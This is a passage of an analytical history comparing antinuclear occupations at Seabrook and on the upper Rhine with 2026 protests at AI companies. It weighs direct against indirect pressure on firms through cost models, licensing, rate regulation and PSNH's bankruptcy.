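# Protesting companies rather than governments, from the Seabrook occupations to the AI lab protests

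## How a protest can put pressure on a company

Opponents of a technology sometimes take their protest to the companies that build it rather than to the governments that regulate it. Antinuclear groups did this in the United States and Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, and groups worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have done it since 2023. On 30 April 1977, more than 2,000 people occupied the building site of the Seabrook nuclear power plant in New Hampshire, and police arrested 1,414 of them (HISTORY.com Editors, 2023, *Over 2,000 protesters occupy the Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant construction site*). On 21 March 2026, dozens of protesters went from Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of OpenAI and xAI (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). They asked the three companies' chief executives to commit publicly to stop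 developing frontier models, the most capable AI models yet built, if all other major developers credibly did the same. Both protests raise the question of what people with no seat on a company's board can do to change what it builds.

Protesters can put direct pressure on a company by making its course expensive or embarrassing enough that its managers change it without anyone else stepping in. They can also apply indirect pressure by persuading or pushing someone with power over the company to act, such as a regulator, a legislator, a court, an investor, a customer or an employee. A utility that abandons a reactor because occupiers keep its bulldozers idle has yielded to direct pressure. If it abandons the reactor because the occupation frightened its lenders, the pressure was indirect. The two are often hard to tell apart from outside, since a manager may give way for fear of a regulator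 who has not yet acted.

The economist David Baron drew a different line. Private politics, the term that Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, introduced, covers conflicts that the parties fight and settle without relying on law or government. Direct pressure is private politics, but so is some indirect pressure. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, describe how the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, wanted timber companies to stop logging old-growth forests and began with their customers. The copy-shop chain Kinko's and the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's agreed to stop selling or buying old-growth products. Boise Cascade, a timber company facing the loss of part of its market, then agreed to stop the logging. No public authority took part, yet customers did the work. (Baron and Diermeier themselves use "direct" and "indirect"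 for the choice of target, the company or its customers and suppliers, which is a narrower distinction.)

### When a company gives way

In 2006 the political scientist Joseph Luders proposed that two costs explain how businesses in the American South responded to the civil rights movement. The disruption cost is what a company loses if the protest continues. The concession cost is the "actual or anticipated losses resulting from acceding to movement demands" (Luders, quoted by Turner and De Fazio in *Vacillators or Resisters?*). For example, a store that opened its lunch counter to black customers risked losing white ones. Protesters win when they make the disruption cost outweigh the concession cost, according to the summary of Luders's argument in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015).

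Since either cost can be high or low, Luders predicts four responses. A company that faces high disruption costs and low concession costs accommodates the protesters, while one that faces low disruption costs and high concession costs resists them. When both costs are high, the company wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression. When both are low, it conforms to local custom. Managers respond more to the losses they expect than to the losses so far. Many white business leaders at first thought the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960 would fizzle out, but by May one store manager complained that the end showed no "inkling of being in sight" (quoted in Biggs and Andrews).

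Baron and Diermeier put much the same comparison into a formula. Let π₀ be the company's profit if it carries on as before and π₁ its profit if it meets the demand. Let h be the harm the activists will do if it refuses and r any reward they offer if it agrees, such as public praise or a credible promise to leave it alone. The company concedes if

π₁ + r ≥ π₀ − h, or equivalently h + r ≥ π₀ − π₁.

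The right-hand side of the second version is the concession cost. On the left-hand side, h is the disruption cost, and r is a term that Luders's comparison doesn't include. Baron and Diermeier also allow for a "recalcitrant" company, which refuses on principle, regardless of how the two sides compare.

The pressure a protest puts on a company can depend on how much the company has already spent, as some invented figures show. Suppose a utility has borrowed and spent $1 billion on a half-built reactor. At 10 percent a year, each day's delay costs it about $270,000 in interest. Protesters who want the plant cancelled occupy the site and stop work. Idle crews and hired machinery add $230,000 a day, bringing the daily cost to $500,000. If the utility can recover its money from customers only once the plant runs, cancelling costs it the whole $1 billion. If the protesters had come earlier, when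 the utility had spent $20 million and employed a small crew, a day's delay would have cost it only about $55,000, but cancelling would have cost only $20 million.

Suppose the same crowd protests at the door of an AI company with revenue of $10 billion a year. The company's models run in distant data centres and most of its staff can work from home for a day, so the protest costs it $250,000 in lost hours and extra guards. If the company stops developing frontier models while its rivals carry on, it expects to lose a tenth of its revenue, or $1 billion, to them within a year. If every rival stops too, its customers have no better alternative, and the loss might be $100 million. Meeting a smaller demand, such as publishing a safety report before the next release, might cost $200,000.

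| Company and demand | Cost of one day's protest | Cost of conceding | Days until the costs match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, $1 billion spent: cancel the plant | $500,000 | $1 billion | 2,000 |
| Utility, $20 million spent: cancel the plant | $55,000 | $20 million | about 360 |
| AI company: pause alone | $250,000 | $1 billion | 4,000 |
| AI company: pause with all rivals | $250,000 | $100 million | 400 |
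| AI company: publish a safety report | $250,000 | $200,000 | less than 1 |

These figures leave out the profit the utility would have earned on a finished plant and what the AI company hopes to earn from future models, both of which raise the cost of conceding. Even without them, a day's protest costs either company far less than a large concession would, though it can cost at least as much as a small one. The gap narrows mainly when other people's actions add to the company's losses. If the occupation helps to bring about a two-year licensing delay, the utility pays $200 million in interest alone. If ten senior researchers resign after the blockade and each costs $5 million to replace, the AI company loses as much as it would from 200 days of blocked doors.

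The table also shows the purpose of a conditional pause. A company that concedes alone loses business to its competitors, and managers have long known this. Biggs and Andrews report that in Austin, Texas, in 1960, the managers of the Woolworths and Kress stores would not desegregate their lunch counters unless locally owned stores joined them. Baron and Diermeier describe how, after Citigroup met the Rainforest Action Network's demands on lending, its chief executive offered to telephone Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the group's next two targets, and urge them to do the same. A conditional pause binds a company only if the others also agree to it, which removes much of the disadvantage of going first. It also lets each company answer protesters by saying that the others have not agreed.

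Some scholars doubt that targets weigh costs in this way. Turner and De Fazio applied Luders's scheme to Northern Ireland in 1968, where William Craig, the minister of home affairs, faced high costs whether he conceded or resisted. The scheme predicts that he would vacillate, but he resisted throughout, lost his cabinet post and went on opposing the civil rights movement for years. They conclude that the scheme leaves out ideology and emotion. Craig was a politician, but the same objection applies to any company whose leaders believe in what they are building, and it may apply especially to founders. Biggs and Andrews also describe the case made by sceptics, who think the costs that protesters impose are usually too small to matter compared with public opinion and party politics. The invented figures above give the sceptics some support on direct pressure.

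### Why activists go to the company

One reason to target a company, even though direct pressure is so weak, is that the company makes the decision. King (2011) argues that disruption should matter more in companies than in the state, because a company leaves its decisions to a few senior managers. In a legislature with hundreds of members, protesters who persuade one member gain only one vote.

Activists also turn to companies when they cannot get the government to act. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, failed to get the US Senate to raise fuel-economy standards. Baron and Diermeier record that its director then announced it was "going now to the customers". In her book on anti-corporate activism in the United States, Soule places the general shift to targeting companies directly in the 1970s and 1980s. Until then, activists had mostly tried to change companies through government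 regulation or organised labour, but deregulation and the decline of the unions weakened both routes.

A third argument starts from companies' influence over governments. In *Levers of Power* (Verso Books, 2020), Kevin Young, Tarun Banerjee and Michael Schwartz argue that business gets its way in Washington more through its control of investment than through donations and lobbying. Officials fear a "capital strike", in which companies refuse to invest or move their money elsewhere, so they try to keep business content. On this view, a movement that wants a new law may do better to hurt the companies that oppose the law than to petition politicians. In a Truthout interview, *Reforms Are Won When Social Movements Inflict Real Costs*, Young gave the example of Birmingham, Alabama, where civil rights campaigners boycotted the downtown shops and the shops' owners then got the police to stand down.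 Young and Schwartz (2014) point out in *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* that protesters need not win the company over, because it is enough to weaken its ability or will to fight a reform.

*Levers of Power* reverses the order of indirect pressure as defined above: protesters put pressure on a company, which then puts pressure on the government. Andrews and Gaby (2015), in *Local Protest and Federal Policy*, find something close to this pattern in the origins of the Civil Rights Act of 1964: most of the protest was aimed at local businesses, but it influenced President Kennedy's decision in 1963 to seek major legislation. Young and Schwartz base their general claim on five cases in which such pressure contributed to a change of policy. That claim is harder to judge, because the five cases show that the approach can succeed but not how often movements have tried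 it and failed.

### What a US utility needed to build and run a reactor

How much indirect pressure protesters can put on a company depends on how many other people must approve its project. An American reactor in the 1970s and 1980s needed approval from many people.

A utility needed two licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that took over reactor regulation in 1975. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the steps. For a construction permit, the utility submitted a safety analysis of the design and the site. The NRC's staff and then an independent advisory committee reviewed it, and the agency published an environmental impact statement. A three-member board then had to hold a public hearing. Opponents could petition to join as full parties, which gave them more standing than members of the public who only made statements.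 When the plant neared completion, the utility applied for an operating licence. A hearing was not automatic at this stage, but people whose interests the licence might affect could request one. Lochbaum's *Nuclear Licensing* (2014) notes that each step was a legal process open to opponents. Since 1989 a utility has been able to apply for a single combined licence instead.

Before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, state and local governments took part in planning for emergencies outside a plant's fence on what the NRC called "a voluntary basis". The accident led to a 1980 rule that required a utility to submit state and local emergency plans to the NRC along with its own, and the agency would issue no new operating licence without a satisfactory plan. A governor or county that declined to draw one up could therefore hold up a finished reactor. Delay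 at that stage was expensive because the utility had already borrowed nearly all the money it would need. If the invented utility above had spent $2 billion on a completed plant, waiting for a licence would cost it about $550,000 a day in interest, slightly more than the occupation did. In 1987 the NRC weakened the state and local governments' hold with a new rule for cases where they would not cooperate. According to the NRC's *History of Emergency Preparedness*, the agency recognised in this rule that officials would do their best in a real emergency anyway.

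A utility pays for a plant largely by selling bonds and shares, and it repays investors out of its customers' bills. A state commission sets those bills, allowing the utility to recover its running costs and earn a return on its "rate base", the value of the plant that serves customers. States disagreed over whether to include an unfinished reactor, known as construction work in progress (CWIP), in the rate base. If it is included, customers start paying years before they receive any electricity from it, as *The Hidden Tax on Your Power Bill*, a Manhattan Institute paper critical of the practice, explains. Otherwise, the utility carries the cost until the plant is complete, and its lenders bear the risk.

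In 1979 New Hampshire's supreme court held that the state commission could let Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH), Seabrook's lead owner, charge customers for construction work if the company proved that it needed the money to stay financially sound and raise capital, according to LexPlug's summary of *Legislative Utility Consumers' Council v. Public Service Co*. Governor Hugh Gallen and his allies in the legislature opposed such charges and drafted a statute that, InDepthNH observes, makes the same point three times. The statute, the New Hampshire General Court's *Public Utility Rate Base; Exclusions*, bars any charge for a plant until it is "actually providing service to consumers".

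The ban that kept cash from PSNH during construction also made stopping more expensive, which bears on Luders's comparison. In 1984 the state's supreme court ruled that PSNH could not charge customers for its investment in Pilgrim 2, a reactor that its owners had abandoned, because the plant would never provide service (Environmental Law Reporter, *In re Public Service Company of New Hampshire*, 1984). Cancelling Seabrook therefore meant losing the whole investment, while finishing it offered a chance of getting the money back. A company in that position may well keep building long after the project has begun to threaten its survival. PSNH kept building, and in January 1988 it filed for bankruptcy with $2.1 billion invested in Seabrook, two days after the court upheld the ban and refused it an emergency rate increase, as The Harvard Crimson's *Seabrook Plant Files for Bankruptcy* reported.

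### What an AI developer needs

An AI company needs far fewer permissions. No US federal law requires it to get a licence before it trains or releases a model. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but this gives the state no power to approve a model beforehand. Even rules like these were in dispute when the marchers set out in March 2026. Campbell reports that the White House had just released a framework for national legislation, and that President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws the year before.

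Britain has no licensing statute for frontier models either, and the government's AI Security Institute tests them before release by agreement with the developers. The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act of 2024 requires the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. But it acts on models after they have been trained, and a developer does not need its consent to train one.

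Opponents of an AI model have no construction hearing to join and no operating licence to contest, and no state commission decides whether the company may charge customers for its next model while still training it. Data centres are different because they need land, power and usually a local permit. On the model itself, protesters might influence mostly the company's customers, investors and employees, along with legislators who could require approvals for models.

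## The Seabrook occupations and the fate of the plant, 1976 to 1990

In 1972 the Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH) ordered two reactors for Seabrook, a fishing town of about 5,000 people beside a salt marsh. It estimated the cost at about $900 million, planned to pay half of that itself, and expected the first reactor to run by 1979. The town favoured the plan at first. *Seabrook* (Bupp, 1985), a business history of the project, describes a town meeting that approved it unanimously after the selectmen pointed out how much revenue it would bring. By the spring of 1976 many residents had changed their minds, and a town meeting voted 768 to 632 against the plant, as The Harvard Crimson reported a year later. The vote was not binding, because licensing was a federal matter, and Governor Meldrim Thomson encouraged PSNH to build anyway.

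### From the town vote to 1,414 arrests

A federal licensing board approved the construction permit on 29 June 1976. In July, opponents from across New England founded the Clamshell Alliance, named in solidarity with the local shellfish and the people who lived by gathering them. Some founders had testified at hearings for years and had lost faith in them. *Taking Direct Action*, the alliance's own history, gives as one reason that federal regulators had never denied a reactor a permit, which is not quite right. According to Bupp, the NRC's predecessor rejected PSNH's first choice of site, near Portsmouth, because bombers flew from a nearby air base, but the company then moved the plant down the coast.

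The alliance decided to occupy the site, as protesters at Wyhl in West Germany had done in 1975, and to bring ten times as many people each time as the time before. Eighteen New Hampshire residents walked down the railway tracks onto the site on 1 August 1976, and police arrested all of them. Three weeks later police arrested about 180 people. The alliance then gave itself eight months to prepare for the next attempt.

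Much of that time went on training. Elizabeth Boardman and Sukie Rice of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, devised five-hour sessions in which groups of 15 to 20 recruits discussed nonviolence and acted out confrontations. According to the Harvard Crimson, each group then became an "affinity group" that stayed together during the occupation. It carried food, shelter and medical supplies for up to four days, had a supporter outside the site to send in more, and chose representatives to help decide tactics during the occupation. Groups made decisions by consensus, a Quaker practice in which members talk until everyone's concerns are met as far as possible, instead of voting.

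The preparation mattered because Governor Thomson was predicting bloodshed. Two days before the occupation of 30 April 1977, he called it "a thinly disguised act of terrorism". The next day he agreed with PSNH to let the protesters onto the whole site except a newly fenced 40-acre compound containing all the buildings. About 2,000 people camped on a dirt parking lot beside the fence, where they flew kites and threw frisbees, and the police threw some of the frisbees back. On Sunday, police began carrying away the 1,414 people who refused to leave.

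Thomson made the arrests a much bigger event than the occupation. Earlier occupiers had gone home after promising to return for trial, but this time the state demanded bail. Most of the prisoners refused to pay, and the state held them in five National Guard armories. Harvey Wasserman, who helped run the alliance's press work, recalls in Common Dreams (2007) that reporters from around the world followed the standoff, and that the state released the last 550 or so prisoners without bail on 13 May. The prisoners had trained in small groups and expected to go to jail together, which prepared them to hold out. Their refusal cost the state an estimated $1 million, according to the history of neighbouring Hampton published by the Lane Memorial Library. New Hampshire taxpayers paid for this, and PSNH had no part in running the armories.

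### The legal rally and the split

The alliance planned its next occupation for 24 June 1978 and hoped for 18,000 people. By then a tall fence surrounded the site, so occupiers would have to cut through it or climb over. Some members thought cutting the fence would break the alliance's informal rule against damaging property and lose it local support. Others thought an occupation that stayed outside the fence was pointless. While they argued, the state's attorney general, Thomas Rath, offered them a lawful rally on the site if everyone left afterwards.

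Deciding by consensus had held the small groups together, but the alliance now had only weeks to consult groups all over New England on a question that divided them. The Clamshell Alliance believes that Rath timed his offer for this reason. Its coordinating committee first replied with conditions, including an immediate end to construction, and the state took this as a refusal. Then residents who had promised their land as campsites began to withdraw their offers, fearing violence from the police, the occupiers or both. The committee accepted the Rath proposal without waiting for the member groups to agree.

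In turnout, the decision worked. Between 10,000 and 20,000 people came to the rally, several times as many as in 1977. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, written by a former alliance staff member, notes that they included many local people who would have avoided civil disobedience. But members who had wanted an occupation felt that the committee had broken the alliance's own rules. Some of them left to form the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, and the alliance never regained its numbers.

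The new coalition tried to take the site by force of numbers and equipment. In October 1979 at least 2,000 people arrived with bolt cutters, grappling hooks and wooden shields, and police drove them back with tear gas, riot sticks and fire hoses. According to the alliance's history, the protesters got through the fence first, though Hampton's history has the police turning them away. At the end of May 1980 about 1,500 people tried again, but the authorities kept them out and made only about 40 arrests, so this time there were no crowded armories and no bail strike. NH Radical History concedes that the state now came off better with the public than the protesters did.

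The Clamshell Alliance itself had begun to look at where PSNH got its money. In October 1979, on the fiftieth anniversary of the Wall Street crash, a coalition of about 100 antinuclear groups blocked the entrance to the New York Stock Exchange, and police arrested 1,045 people. Renny Cushing, one of the alliance's founders, came up with the idea, and alliance members wrote the handbooks for the action. The target made sense because the industry depended on borrowed money, but there is little sign that investors responded. PSNH raised $200 million from outside investors in 1980, according to figures that Bupp took from its annual report.

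### What the occupations cost PSNH

Protesters at Seabrook could have put direct pressure on PSNH by idling crews and machinery, but the dates of their actions suggest they did little of this. Both occupations of August 1976 took place on Sundays. The large occupation of 1977 ran from a Saturday to a Sunday, when federal regulators had already stopped work on the plant. The 1978 rally was legal and took place over a long weekend, and the occupation attempt of May 1980 fell on Memorial Day weekend. PSNH lost at most a few working days to these actions, and quite possibly none. In March 1979, hundreds of people also tried to block the delivery of a reactor vessel, and 170 were arrested, but PSNH still received the vessel.

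Guarding the site cost little compared with building the plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook anti-nuclear protest* gives an estimate of up to $750,000 for keeping protesters out in May 1980, of which the state had budgeted $177,000. PSNH spent $233 million on construction that year, or about $640,000 a day, so even if the company had paid the whole security bill, it would have equaled little more than one day's construction spending. High interest rates did far more damage, and in March 1980 they had forced PSNH to lay off 2,500 construction workers. A company spokesman admitted that it worried more about financing than about demonstrations.

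In Luders's terms, PSNH faced a low disruption cost and a fairly high concession cost, and it resisted, as his scheme predicts. Bupp blames the plant's troubles on the company's managers and government regulators, and his year-by-year account never mentions the Clamshell Alliance. *Seabrook snafu*, another article in The Christian Science Monitor, does list demonstrations among the reasons for the rising bill, along with inflation, strikes, new regulations and mismanagement. But the demonstrations stopped so little work that they could have added much to the bill only by influencing someone other than the company.

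### The fight over cooling water

Regulators stopped work at Seabrook twice, both times over the plan to cool the plant with seawater. PSNH planned to draw in more than a billion gallons a day through a tunnel under the seabed and pump it back about 40 degrees warmer. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, which residents of Hampton and Hampton Falls had founded in 1969, argued in hearings and in court that the hot water would kill shellfish and other marine life.

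According to Bupp, the regional head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the tunnels in 1975 but reversed himself in November 1976. The construction permit depended on his approval, so the NRC withdrew it early in 1977. The EPA's national head, Douglas Costle, overruled him in June, and work resumed on 1 August. The league went to court, and in February 1978 a federal appeals court threw out Costle's decision because he had relied on evidence that the plant's opponents had had no chance to question. On 21 July the NRC suspended the permit again, and 1,800 workers lost their jobs. Costle then approved the tunnels a second time, and the workers returned on 10 August.

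By Bupp's own dates, crews worked for several months from the summer of 1976 and for nearly a year from August 1977, so he seems to exaggerate when he writes that the dispute paralysed the project for three years. The halts did not cause the first large rise in the estimated cost, which had reached about $2 billion in 1976, before the NRC first withdrew the permit, though the wait for that permit may account for part of the rise. Still, PSNH lost months of work to the two halts and at most a few days to all the occupations combined.

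It is unclear whether the occupations helped bring about the halts. The EPA's regional head changed his mind three months after the first arrests. Bupp acknowledges that the man had political ambitions, but thinks it just as likely that he was making an honest decision on a question that divided the experts. In June 1978, several hundred members of the Clamshell Alliance sat down in the street outside the NRC's offices in Washington, a few weeks before the NRC suspended the permit for the second time. But by then the appeals court had already struck down the approval on which the permit rested, so the league's lawsuit is enough to explain the suspension.

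### Voters and the charge for unfinished plant

Voters and investors turned out to be more dangerous to PSNH than the occupiers. On 25 May 1978 the state's Public Utilities Commission let the company include $111 million of construction work in progress (CWIP), most of it not yet near completion, in its rate base. Customers' bills rose by about 20 percent, and Bupp attributes half of the increase to Seabrook. The legislature had passed a bill to forbid such charges, but Thomson vetoed it. That autumn his Democratic opponent, Hugh Gallen, campaigned with bumper stickers that read "Whip CWIP" and defeated him.

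Gallen signed the ban on 7 May 1979. By then, PSNH's customers had been paying for construction work in progress for just under a year (New Hampshire Supreme Court, 1988).

It is hard to tell how much of this was the Clamshell Alliance's doing. One of its founders, Jeff Brummer, worked to make the financing of Seabrook the main issue of the 1978 election, and publicity from the armories must have helped people connect their electricity bills with the plant. But according to Hampton's town history, the ban passed mainly because ratepayers objected to paying for a plant that might never be finished, which people can do without having any view on nuclear power. Gallen was not an ally of the occupiers. He condemned the law-breaking of May 1980, praised the police for their restraint, and in 1981 backed a $500 million bond measure that would have rescued PSNH. The measure failed in the state House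 by 168 votes to 167, according to the Clamshell Alliance's *Nukes’ Achilles Heel*. With a margin of one vote, any group that persuaded a single legislator can claim to have decided the result, and the antinuclear campaigners were one of several such groups.

Losing the charge drove PSNH to look for buyers for part of its half-share in the plant. In March 1979 a consortium of town-owned power companies in Massachusetts offered to take 14 percent. The accident at Three Mile Island followed, and by October the consortium would take no more than 6 percent. Bupp attributes the change to the accident, while the Clamshell Alliance credits its members, who campaigned against the purchase in town meetings and on local electricity boards. These explanations are compatible, because the accident gave the campaigners an argument that their neighbours could no longer dismiss.

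### A company that would not stop

PSNH's accounts for 1980 show the effect of the ban. The company reported a profit of $60 million, but that included $72 million it had not received. The $72 million was an accounting entry for the return its investors would have earned if the money tied up in construction had been producing income. Without this entry, and with depreciation added back, PSNH had taken in about $5 million in cash. It paid out $48 million in dividends and spent $233 million on construction. Bupp concludes that the managers were "liquidating their company" to finish the plant. He thinks that writing off Seabrook in 1980 would have been painful but hardly fatal.

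PSNH kept investing in the plant after the ban. It had invested $214 million in the first reactor by the end of April 1979, a week before the ban, and $1.77 billion by the end of 1987. It therefore invested 88 percent of that money after its managers knew that customers would pay nothing until the plant ran. The New Hampshire Supreme Court made a similar point when it refused the company relief, writing that "essentially, the company seeks a bailout." The court noted that PSNH had kept building despite the ban, and that its lenders and shareholders had received a higher return for taking the risk.

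Bupp's timing matters because PSNH could recover nothing from a cancelled plant. In 1980, with about $400 million in the first reactor, PSNH could probably have absorbed the loss. A few years later it probably could not, and finishing the plant had become its only way to survive. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Even in the homestretch, Seabrook reactor faces formidable obstacles* (1985), the head of the company by then managing the project conceded that anyone who proposed Seabrook as a new venture "would need his head examined".

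The second reactor was easier to give up, since PSNH had built less than a quarter of it. The opponents who mattered most here were regulators, lawyers and the plant's other owners. By its own account, the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental law group, left safety aside and argued before the state commission that New England did not need the power and that the reactor was a poor investment. In January 1982 the commission ordered work on the reactor to stop, but the state's supreme court overturned the order that December. In August 1983 Connecticut's regulators told the two Connecticut utilities with shares in Seabrook to stop paying for the second reactor. PSNH halted work a month later and never resumed. The owners had spent about $900 million on the reactor by the time they formally cancelled it.

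In April 1984 PSNH ran out of money for the first reactor as well and laid off 5,200 workers. Construction, which the occupiers had set out to stop in 1976, halted for about three months, until the court let the company borrow another $425 million.

### The fight over evacuation

PSNH finished the first reactor in mid-1986 but could not switch it on because it lacked satisfactory evacuation plans for the area, which the NRC had required since 1980. On a summer weekend, as many as 100,000 people crowded onto Hampton Beach, two miles from the reactor, and the roads jammed whenever a thunderstorm sent them home. Consultants estimated that evacuating the beach would take six or seven hours. One town official called that figure a "joke", according to the Lane Memorial Library's history, and most of Hampton's public employees said they would not stay at work in an accident.

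Six Massachusetts towns also lay within ten miles of the plant. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit evacuation plans for them, saying no plan could work. New York officials were using the same tactic against the Shoreham reactor on Long Island. New Hampshire, whose governor, John Sununu, supported the plant, drew up plans for 17 towns, but some of them refused to take part. The Los Angeles Times article *Utility Claims Bankruptcy as Seabrook Delays Mount* reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency then rejected those plans because they would not protect the summer crowds.

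The delay, which the governor caused by declining to send in a document, cost PSNH far more than any blockade at Seabrook had. In 1987 the state commission put the company's cost of borrowing at 15.28 percent. On the $1.77 billion invested in the first reactor, that comes to about $270 million a year, or some $740,000 a day. The interest due was lower than this, because some of the money came from shareholders, who could go without dividends. Even so, customers paid the company only about $470 million a year for electricity, and it had other bills to meet.

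The NRC's rule change of autumn 1987 allowed the agency to bypass Dukakis and approve a plan that Seabrook's owners had already prepared for the Massachusetts towns. Opponents challenged the rule in court, but the reactor began low-power tests in June 1989 and started supplying electricity in 1990. Hundreds of people protested against the tests by climbing over the fence on ladders, and police made at least 687 arrests. This was the last mass action at the site, and it had no visible effect on the licence.

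The occupations may have influenced Dukakis indirectly. He was preparing to run for president, and opposition to Seabrook was popular among Democrats, particularly after Chernobyl, partly because the occupations had turned a local power station into a national issue. But the towns around the plant had their own reasons to fear that traffic would block an evacuation, and the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League had raised the problem as early as 1972, four years before the Clamshell Alliance formed.

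### Bankruptcy and the final bill

By the summer of 1987 investors would no longer lend to PSNH. In October it missed a payment on $800 million of its bonds. It had also asked the state for an emergency rate increase of 15 percent, and after the court refused, it filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1988. No major investor-owned electric utility had done so since the Great Depression.

According to the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Appeal of Richards* (1991), PSNH attributed its bankruptcy to the size of its investment in Seabrook, the delay in getting a licence, and the ban on charging customers for construction. Opponents of the plant had fought for the delay and the ban, but the size of the investment was largely the company's own choice. Without so large an investment, neither the delay nor the ban would have bankrupted the company.

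Estimates of Seabrook's cost rose almost every year. The estimates up to 1984 come from Bupp, and the 1988 figure comes from the Los Angeles Times.

| Date | Estimated cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $900 million | Two reactors |
| 1976 | About $2 billion | Two reactors |
| March 1979 | $2.6 billion | Two reactors |
| March 1980 | $3.2 billion | Two reactors |
| End of 1981 | $3.6 billion | Two reactors |
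| December 1982 | $5.25 billion | Two reactors |
| March 1984 | $10.1 billion | Two reactors, according to the engineering firm in charge; PSNH put it at no more than $6.9 billion |
| January 1988 | $5.4 billion | The plant with one finished reactor |
| 1990 | $6.2 billion to nearly $7 billion | The plant with one working reactor |

The last row is a range because later accounts differ. The Clamshell Alliance gives $6.2 billion in one place and $6.5 billion in another, RE Magazine's *A Nightmare Named Seabrook* gives $6.6 billion, and InDepthNH gives nearly $7 billion. By any of these figures, New England's utilities paid around seven times the original price of the whole plant for half of it.

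Customers eventually paid for much of the reactor. Another utility, Northeast Utilities, agreed to buy PSNH for $2.3 billion on condition that rates rose by 5.5 percent a year for seven years, which compounds to about 45 percent. The ban had protected ratepayers during construction and had helped to ruin the shareholders, but it did not stop the reactor from opening.

### Did the movement stop American reactor building?

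Wasserman makes a much larger claim for the Clamshell Alliance. In Common Dreams, he calls the Seabrook demonstrations "key to keeping nearly 880 US reactors unbuilt". That figure is the difference between the 1,000 American reactors President Nixon wanted by the year 2000 and the total the country reached, which was never as many as 120. Nobody had ordered most of those 880 reactors. His article also notes that no American reactor ordered since 1974 had been completed when he wrote, though two in Georgia have been finished since. The last successful orders of that era thus came two years before the first 18 people walked down the tracks at Seabrook, and new orders had fallen steeply by then.

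Nuclear power had lost its cost advantage over coal at about the same time. Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, compared the construction costs of reactors and coal plants, the main alternative. Because nuclear fuel was cheaper, a reactor could cost 20 to 40 percent more to build and still produce electricity at the same price over its lifetime. Reactors completed in 1971 cost 5 percent more to build than coal plants completed that year, but by 1978 the gap was 50 percent. If the gap widened steadily, it passed through the break-even range between about 1973 and 1976. The real cost of a new reactor rose sixfold over roughly fifteen years.

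Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had planned. PSNH's staff had forecast growth of 7 percent a year through the 1970s, a rate at which demand doubles in ten years, and few people had disputed it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Public utilities desperate to recoup money invested in nuclear power* attributes the industry's collapse to slumping demand and rising construction costs. It quotes the energy analyst Amory Lovins as saying that the fundamental problem was economics rather than politics. Lovins was a critic of nuclear power and had spoken at a conference that inspired the alliance's own energy fair. High interest rates also hurt any utility with a half-built plant.

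Opponents still play a part in this rival explanation. Komanoff traces most of the rise in cost to stricter safety rules, which forced utilities to redesign plants they were already building, and to managers who coped badly with the changes. Some of those rules existed because critics had demanded them. At hearings that began in 1972 and took up 125 days, outsiders challenged the emergency cooling systems of the standard American reactor, and regulators afterwards tightened their requirements. Bupp regards this as a turning point and argues that effective opposition to nuclear power always rested on technical arguments. Opponents therefore helped make reactors too expensive, and the first to do so were engineers and lawyers at hearings.

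Henry Bedford's book on the plant, as summarised in Publishers Weekly's *Seabrook Station*, argues that citizens' groups failed to prevent licensing because they lacked money, scientific expertise and political power. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989* rates the campaign more favourably, giving it 7.5 points out of 10, including 4 out of 6 for achieving its goals. That seems generous for a campaign whose ultimate goal was to keep the plant from operating, unless one credits it with the delays and the bankruptcy, which others mostly caused.

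The occupations plausibly drew public attention. Before 1977 few people outside New England had heard of Seabrook, and within two years similar alliances had formed across the country. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a network of trained local groups was ready to argue about it in town meetings, utility hearings and elections. That may have lost PSNH the sale of part of its share and the 1981 bond measure, both of which it badly needed. It is much harder to argue that attention decided whether reactors got built. By 1988, as the New Hampshire Supreme Court observed, utilities in states with no ban on construction charges had abandoned reactors they had begun. PSNH had by then finished one of its two reactors, despite the ban and the best-known antinuclear protests in the country.

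## Wyhl and Kaiseraugst: occupied sites where no reactor was built

Wyhl, the West German village whose example inspired the Clamshell Alliance, lies on the upper Rhine. Protesters first occupied a reactor site there in February 1975. Six weeks later, others occupied a site farther up the river at Kaiseraugst, near the Swiss city of Basel. Both occupations lasted far longer than any at Seabrook, and neither site got a reactor. But the plan for Wyhl lasted eight years after the occupation ended, and the plan for Kaiseraugst lasted thirteen, so the occupations alone can't explain why the projects ended.

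### Wyhl

Kernkraftwerk Süd (KWS), a company owned by the regional utilities Badenwerk and Energie-Versorgung Schwaben, planned to build two reactors of about 1,300 megawatts each at Wyhl, in a wood beside the river. It had given up an earlier site at the nearby town of Breisach because of local opposition. Winegrowers in the surrounding hills feared that vapour from the cooling towers would block the sun from their vines.

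The state of Baden-Württemberg both decided on the licence and owned part of Badenwerk. At the licensing hearings in 1974, opponents complained that this made the chairman biased. On the second day they walked out carrying a coffin inscribed "The Death of Democracy?", according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. The Protestant Church supported them, and 22 scientists from Freiburg signed a statement on the plant's risks. The village was less hostile to the plant, and in a vote on 12 January 1975, 55 percent favoured selling the land to KWS and 43 percent opposed it.

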